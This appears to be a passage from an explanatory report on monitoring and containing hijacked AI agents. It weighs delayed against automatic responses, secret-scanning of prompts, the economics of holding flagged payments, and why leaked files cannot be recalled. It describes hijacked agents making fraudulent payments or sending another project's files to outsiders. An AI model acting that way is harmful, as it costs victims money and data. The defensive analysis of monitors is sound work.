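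In simulations, *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reached a precision of 99.4% by confirming alarms only when there was enough evidence, but this delayed confirmation. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies that wait instead of acting on every signal. Waiting is suitable when an intruder explores a database for several days, as the thieves of the Drift tokens did. It doesn't help when a hijacked agent needs to make only one payment, unless the bank holds the money in the meantime.

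Simple automatic checks are another way to cope with many alarms. Uber had too many alerts about exposed passwords for people to review, so it added a program that searches prompts for such secrets and blocks them before they leave the user's computer. The program looks for known formats and unusually random strings. It flagged 212 suspected secrets in hundreds of thousands of sessions, and 206 were real. Li, Hu and colleagues caution that simple checks like this fail against attacks that can be recognised only from their context.

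The invoice firm might as well have a program compare every payment, flagged or not, with the purchase order and the supplier's registered account, since this takes almost no effort. The behavioural alarm is then more useful for deciding when to do more laborious checks, such as phoning the supplier.

Even an alarm that is probably false can be worth acting on if the response is easy to undo. Suppose the bank holds every flagged payment until someone confirms it, and gets 9 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. If each hijack would have cost €1,000, the holds save €9,000, so they are worthwhile if each needless hold costs less than €9, including the cost of checking it. This assumes that the check always reaches the right answer.

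Canale's simulation shows some disadvantages of automatic responses. Automatic containment stopped 17 attacks, typically within 8.9 minutes, and left 6 alerts a day for people to review. Having a person review every alert stopped 32 attacks, but took 28.7 minutes and 76 reviews a day. Two of the 16 automatic actions each day also affected harmless activity.

Disclosing data can't be reversed the way holding a payment can. If a hijacked debugging agent sends another project's files to an outsider, stopping the agent half a second later doesn't get them back. The monitor would have to pause the agent before it opened or sent the files, and an agent whose legitimate work often involves unfamiliar files would spend much of its time waiting for approval.
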